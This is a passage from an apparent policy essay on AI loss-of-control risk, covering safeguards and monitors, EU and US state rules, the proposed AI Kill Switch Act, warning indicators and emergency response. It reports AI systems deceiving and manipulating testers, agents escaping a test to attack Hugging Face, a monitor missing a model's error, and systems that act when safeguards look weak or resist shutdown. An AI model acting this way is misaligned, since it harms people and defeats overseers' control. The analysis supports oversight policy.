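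Before deployment, operators would work out how an AI system could fail in its particular setting and test it against those failures. Once it was running, people and other AI systems would monitor it, and further measures would restrict its effects on the world. Governments and operators would also need policies on which uses are acceptable and emergency plans they could carry out quickly.

With the same invented numbers, safeguards that contain nine catalysts in ten leave about a 10% chance of loss of control in 20 years. Reducing that to 1% would require containing 99 in 100. Two layers of protection that each miss one catalyst in ten would achieve this, but only if they fail for different reasons. The monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident reached the same mistaken conclusion as the model it was reading, so it would have added nothing as a second layer in that case. A misaligned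 system might also act only when it judged its safeguards to be weak, and then past success would be weak evidence that they would contain the next attempt.

### Which pathway existing rules address

Governments have begun to regulate some of this, although nobody wrote the rules with the two pathways in mind. Most of them concern what developers must disclose about their models, and few limit the access that an operator may give a system:

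| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developers' assessment of risks on both pathways |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Human-led pathway |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers' disclosures and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect in stages from January 2027 | Developers' disclosures, plus independent audits |
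| AI Kill Switch Act | Before a committee of the US House | After a catalyst, on either pathway |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Reported by officials, with no written text | Human-led pathway |

### European rules

Companies that sign the EU's code must assess and mitigate loss of control as a systemic risk. Stix and colleagues note that the code's discussion of this risk covers capabilities such as deception and self-replication, and behaviour such as seeking power and resisting changes to goals. These are mainly warning signs of the AI-led pathway. The code applies to providers of general-purpose models, so it does not regulate how much authority a utility may give an agent built on one.

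The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management and human oversight, are more relevant to the human-led pathway because they depend on what a system is used for. They cover safety-related uses in electricity supply, for example. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, so operators have at least another year to get used to delegating to AI before the duties apply. The Act also excludes military uses, one of the three high-stakes settings that Stix and colleagues identify.

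### California and Illinois

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, which include some cases of loss of control. The law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). As enacted, it counts a loss of control as reportable only if someone dies or is injured, and the attack injured nobody. It also excludes some deceptive behaviour during tests designed to elicit it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

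The law partly covers how AI companies use their own models internally. Large developers must send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. The summaries could show that a company was giving its systems more access, but the law does not limit that access.

Disclosure rules also depend on someone checking that companies comply. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that OpenAI may have broken the law if this is true. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the company checked for these risks, though a missing assessment doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

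Illinois went further by requiring large developers to pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. It was the third state to regulate such developers in this way, after California and New York, and the first to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duties to disclose information to the state and protect whistleblowers begin in January 2027, and those concerning safety frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

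An auditor could discover that a company ignores its own safety framework, but a company that follows a framework allowing agents to run without approval could pass the audit. The state laws apply to developers, so a grid operator in Illinois that stopped requiring approvals would have no duty under SB 315 to tell anyone.

These laws may still influence companies elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states' requirements are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, could undo part of this. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In November one of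 its sponsors published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but no revised text had appeared by the end of the month, so it remains uncertain whether Illinois's audits will begin.

### The proposed power to shut systems down

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, cut off particular users or shut a system down completely. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million each in the previous year. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and in late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current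 session ends.

Companies would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. A company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The bill defines incidents broadly. Unintended conduct counts if it kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. That damage figure is about a fourteenth of the lower limit that Apollo Research uses for bounded loss of control. Some conduct would count even if it caused no damage, such as an AI system changing its own safety restrictions without authorisation while pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The department could therefore intervene well before a catastrophe.

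It could do so only outside tests, however, because the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test. Lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion covers such a case. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". The bill also might not apply to a model until its developer begins to sell it, even if the developer has already given the model wide access to its own research systems. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never offered to customers, and the rest ran on a publicly available one.

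Even a bill without these gaps would not have stopped that attack. Hugging Face locked the agents out a week before OpenAI worked out that they were responsible, and the department can order a company to stop its system only after someone has identified both. The power would be more useful against a slower incident or one that continued after its source was known. Stopping a system could do serious harm if hospitals or utilities depended on it, so the bill directs the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and ways of switching to a backup or an earlier version.

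### Military decisions

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

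An agreement of this kind addresses the competitive pressure on the human-led pathway, where each government may be tempted to delegate for fear that the other will. The reported version gives neither side much assurance. Without a text, nobody knows which decisions it covers or what "involved" means. An officer who glances at a list of targets and approves it is involved, but may exercise no more control than an engineer who has stopped reading an agent's switching plans. Each government would also need some way to check what the other's commanders do in a crisis.

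### Watching for warning signs

Rules on access are of little help if nobody notices that they have failed. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes that governments and companies track loss of control in the way intelligence agencies track other threats, by looking for agreed signs and raising a warning level as they accumulate. It ran two tabletop exercises on the subject, which revealed a gap in knowledge between AI specialists and policymakers. Its seven indicators are:

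- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- acting to avoid shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drifting away from intended behaviour over time

The warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any of these signs. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in real use, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures do not work.

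The incidents of summer 2026 fit this scale badly. The most serious case at the UK AI Security Institute involved deception, manipulation and concealment, which matches level 4, but it happened during a controlled test, which matches level 1. Like the laws, the scale is weak because it relies on a clear line between testing and the real world, and agents have already crossed that line.

All seven indicators also describe what an AI system does, so they could reveal an AI-led pathway, or misalignment in a system that already has dangerous access. They would not show that grid managers had stopped requiring approvals for an agent that behaves perfectly. Monitoring the human-led pathway would require tracking decisions about access, such as how many operators let an agent control equipment and how often they review old permissions. Operators could collect these figures without advances in AI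 research, though they might be reluctant to publish them.

### Emergency response

Once a catalyst has occurred, responders need to stop the harm whether people granted the access or the system took it, but few plans exist for doing so. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach across companies' safety frameworks. The study recommends mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and regular exercises in which developers practise raising the alarm. It also warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

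OpenAI's experience supports the concern about thresholds, since its staff let the tests continue after a security alert in June. The company now requires staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. This rule gives tired or uncertain staff a default to follow, but some false alarms will interrupt legitimate work.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the right response depends on whether an AI system is working against the people responding to the incident. For accidental incidents, such as AI systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, which separate the systems and allow a quick restart. Similar mechanisms already halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast and shut down nuclear reactors when measurements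 leave the safe range.

An adversarial incident calls for deliberate steps of increasing severity, each authorised at a higher level and kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. If they restore normal service too early, they may face the same threat again. Something similar happened when OpenAI let its tests resume in July.

The distinction between accidental and adversarial incidents does not match the two pathways. An agent that people gave authority may turn out to be an adversary, and one that took its authority may fail by accident. Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework. Treating an unexplained incident as adversarial would be safer, but it would keep systems with ordinary faults offline for longer than necessary. Circuit-breakers also suit sudden failures much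 better than gradual disempowerment, which Gruetzemacher classes as accidental too. If people slowly lose the ability to run a system themselves, there may be no abrupt change to trigger a circuit-breaker, and disconnecting the system would expose the loss of skill.

The costs rise steeply with severity. Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes:

- Class 0 disrupts no more than a single data centre.
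- Class 1 may cut off networks or groups of data centres.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

A false alarm at the highest level could itself be a catastrophe, so Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers there. International incidents are also difficult to handle because the relevant data centres may be in several countries. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, but it will help only if each side can quickly work out what has happened on its own territory.

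Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to make shutdowns less damaging before they need one, for instance by securing food and medicine supplies and adding spare power capacity. This could make leaders more willing to act in time. It might also discourage a misaligned system from attempting a takeover, though that is speculation about how such a system would reason. The grid operator could similarly keep engineers who can run the network by hand and let them practise. Their salaries would offset part of the saving that made the agent attractive, and in most years the expense would bring no visible benefit.
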